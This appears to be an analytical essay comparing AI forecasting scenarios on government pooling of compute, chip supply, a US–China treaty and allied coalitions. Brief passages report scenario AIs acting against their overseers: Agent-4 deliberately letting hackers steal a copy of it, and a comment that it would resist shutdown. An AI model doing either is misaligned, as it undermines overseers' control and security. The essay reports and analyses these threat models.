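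So far, the electricity comparison describes the government's behavior better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. The Pentagon has fought Anthropic over the terms for using a model, which is the kind of dispute a customer has with a supplier. But 2027 and 2028 are more important years for his forecast.

The government might not have to take over any companies to run its own project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the government could use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much compute for the project that nobody else could do the largest training runs. The paper notes that experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

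### A war that stops the supply of chips

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, posted soon after AI 2027, keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. In it, a trade war, a depression and an invasion slow AI progress. Its author calls it "optimistic" partly as a joke and doesn't consider it the most likely future.

In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from capturing it. China and the United States rush to build replacements, but even the most optimistic plans take more than four years. China then pools its available resources to overtake the United States. The scenario doesn't specify what share of those resources China pools or how the government gathers them.

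In the United States, the President does the opposite of pooling by limiting the percentage of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself, to leave room for other work. OpenBrain still has the world's largest cluster, but China gains an edge. By early 2027, DeepCent has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher, after a training run that occupied most of its servers for over 90 days. The model makes DeepCent's research about three times as fast.

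The scenario gives no number for the President's limit, but AI 2027's compute shares can illustrate its possible effect. If the limit stopped OpenBrain from using half of its chips, OpenBrain would go from having twice as much compute as China to having the same amount, even if China gained none.

China relies on new chip deliveries to fill its zone at Tianwan in AI 2027, so a halt in new chips would also keep it from filling the zone this way. If deliveries stopped in February 2027, the zone would stay at 2 million H100e, or 40% of China's total. To bring the zone to the 60% it has in August in the scenario, the government would have to take another 1 million H100e from data centers already using them.

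A partial halt would reduce the zone's size more than its share of China's compute. Suppose China stopped getting imported and smuggled chips in February, but Huawei kept supplying 53% of the new compute China would otherwise have added. If the zone got 90% of that, it would have about 3.6 million H100e in August instead of 5 million. Its share of China's compute would still be 53%, because the national total would also be smaller. Huawei may supply less than this, because it has relied on wafers from TSMC.

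The American merger depends much less on new chips, because it transfers data centers that are already running. A war over Taiwan would make that kind of pooling more attractive, since taking over a competitor's chips would be one of the few ways to grow when nobody can buy more.

Neither country could rely on its pooled chips forever, though. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, and the new factories take longer than that. Without other suppliers, most of the pooled chips would be near the end of their lives before replacements arrived.

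In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter described a future in which China doesn't pool its compute because AI never becomes a national priority. If AI agents remained unreliable, the commenter expected Chinese companies to have between a hundredth and a tenth of American companies' training compute in 2027. The smaller gap, a factor of 10, matches the ratio that AI 2027's compute shares give if neither country pools.

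### Three American leaders instead of one

In January 2026, Steven Veld wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project. In it, two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, instead of three to nine months as in AI 2027.

American compute is pooled in two steps. As in AI 2027, someone leaks a memo about Agent-4 in October 2027. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which have already discussed a merger, go through with it in order to beat OpenBrain. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company.

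In November, the White House realizes that China has moved ahead, but not that Agent-4 deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose AI looks more trustworthy. In AI 2027, the company with the most advanced AI absorbs the others, but in this scenario it loses its chips to a safer competitor.

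Veld doesn't give the share of American compute that Elaris ends up with. If the three companies started with equal amounts, the private merger would double Elaris's compute. Buying between half and all of OpenBrain's compute would then add only 25% to 50% to that total. Elaris has more compute than OpenBrain, so the government's contribution would probably be even smaller. In a close race, companies could do most of the pooling before the President stepped in.

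The scenario is inconsistent about how complete the merger is. In the main text, Elaris devotes 20% of its own compute to making AI safe and keeping it under control, but the summary describes this as 20% of the nation's AI-relevant compute. Both can be true only if Elaris has all of the nation's AI-relevant compute.

The United States also sets aside 15% of its AI-relevant compute to give to nations that accept inspections. The White House accepts a smaller project in order to gain allies and discourage other governments from running Agent-4. If the United States had 70% of the world's compute, as in AI 2027, the amount set aside would be 10.5% of the world total, slightly more than China has.

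By early December, the United States has narrowly regained the lead. The merger probably helps, but it is hard to tell how much, because a lot besides compute changed during those weeks. China had gained its lead from the theft of Agent-4 and then stopped running its copies of the model.

In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo says AI 2027's slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down. The American merger in AI 2027 comes after that shutdown, so the flaw weakens the path to it. He also finds Veld's upheaval and treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. He doesn't report how often players in those exercises merge their countries' AI companies.

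### A treaty in place of a merger

Veld's scenario ends with a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI-relevant compute for several months. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next big scenario, released in July 2026, centers on an agreement of this kind. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

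Plan A would spread advanced AI among several companies and countries instead of gathering it in one national project. Frontier training centers would publish their research, and the United States and China would each verify that the other was keeping to the deal. The plan is designed to leave a small gap between the two countries. A secret merger on either side would threaten the agreement, because the other country could take it as the start of a new race.

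The plan would still need extensive government control. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes the US President could simply compel AI companies and reorganize their compute. Private companies own the data centers, Congress controls spending, and courts decide disputes over property. AI 2027's merger faces much the same obstacles.

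A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why the government wouldn't just take over the companies if AI is dangerous enough to justify a deal with China. Public dislike of AI companies might make a takeover popular. The reader thought the Defense Production Act would allow it, but the act's power to take property has expired.

### Changing how many chips each country has

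Some scenarios put much more weight on a country's total compute than on how it divides its chips. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which democracies have a commanding lead because the United States and its allies tightened controls on compute for Chinese AI companies and stopped distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic thinks acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This estimate isn't a neutral forecast, because Anthropic is arguing for a policy that would also weaken its Chinese competitors.

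*Europe 2031* is about the shares of whole regions, which it measures in gigawatts. Its compute forecast doesn't estimate how much of any country's compute a single project would use. At the start of 2026, China had about 11% of the world's AI data center capacity and Europe about 5%. The scenario has two branches for 2031:

| Region | Default | Stronger European policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
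| China | 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | slightly less than 11% |

In the default branch, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls as other regions build faster. In the other branch, European governments decide in 2026 to host much more compute, and most of the new capacity opens in 2030 and 2031. They want enough compute that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off Europe's access to AI.

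Europe's gain comes mostly from the United States, whose total falls slightly, from about 4.6 to 4.4 times China's. But if Europe and the United States worked together, their combined total would rise from 4.9 to 5.6 times China's. So whether European data centers help or hurt the American side depends on whether the allies pool their compute. All of these ratios would be higher if measured in H100e, because Chinese chips are less efficient.

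Pooling compute within one European country wouldn't achieve much. In the default branch, France has 37% of Europe's compute in 2031, the largest share of any country, but that is only about 2% of the world's.

*Europe 2031* also forecasts a sharp slowdown in compute growth, which would make it harder for a government to pool compute by redirecting new chips. World capacity now multiplies by about 2.2 each year, but in the forecast this falls to 1.25 by 2031, partly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. At that rate, a government that took 80% of new capacity for a year would gather only 16% of its country's total, compared with 44% now. Its share of computing performance would be somewhat higher, because newer chips do more work per watt. By 2031, a government that wanted to pool compute quickly would probably have to take over existing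 data centers.

### A proposal for pooling among allies

Aschenbrenner wanted the American project to include close allies. His model was the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026), a Carnegie Endowment policy paper rather than a forecast, proposes a much looser arrangement.

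The paper proposes that democracies form a network to combine their land, electricity, money and strengths in the chip supply chain. Members would approve one another's infrastructure investments faster, work together on critical minerals, and share research on AI safety. The network would have no formal structure, and the paper doesn't propose putting any share of members' chips under one command. It mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to give some customers priority for scarce power equipment.

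The coalition forms without a crisis to prompt it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States will need allies because it is running short of available power and local opposition to data centers is growing. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice the American total.

Adding the allies' present compute would change little. By the paper's figures, the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025, China 14%, and the European Union less than 5%. Including all of the EU's compute would raise the American side's total from 5.4 times China's to at most 5.7 times. The larger benefit would have to come from data centers that allies haven't built yet.

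Many allies are slow builders, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large data center takes from project approval to running chips:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

A data center approved in Germany today would open after the takeoff in AI 2027 had ended. In one financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. The coalition therefore makes more sense as preparation for a long competition than as a response to a sudden race.

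Spreading compute among allies also gives each of them some power over the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of oil exporters. They think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could cause real harm by threatening to switch it off. An American project that relied on foreign data centers would have to keep the support of those governments.

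It would also have to defend the sites. In Veld's scenario, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates in December 2027. In March 2026, two months after the scenario came out, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.
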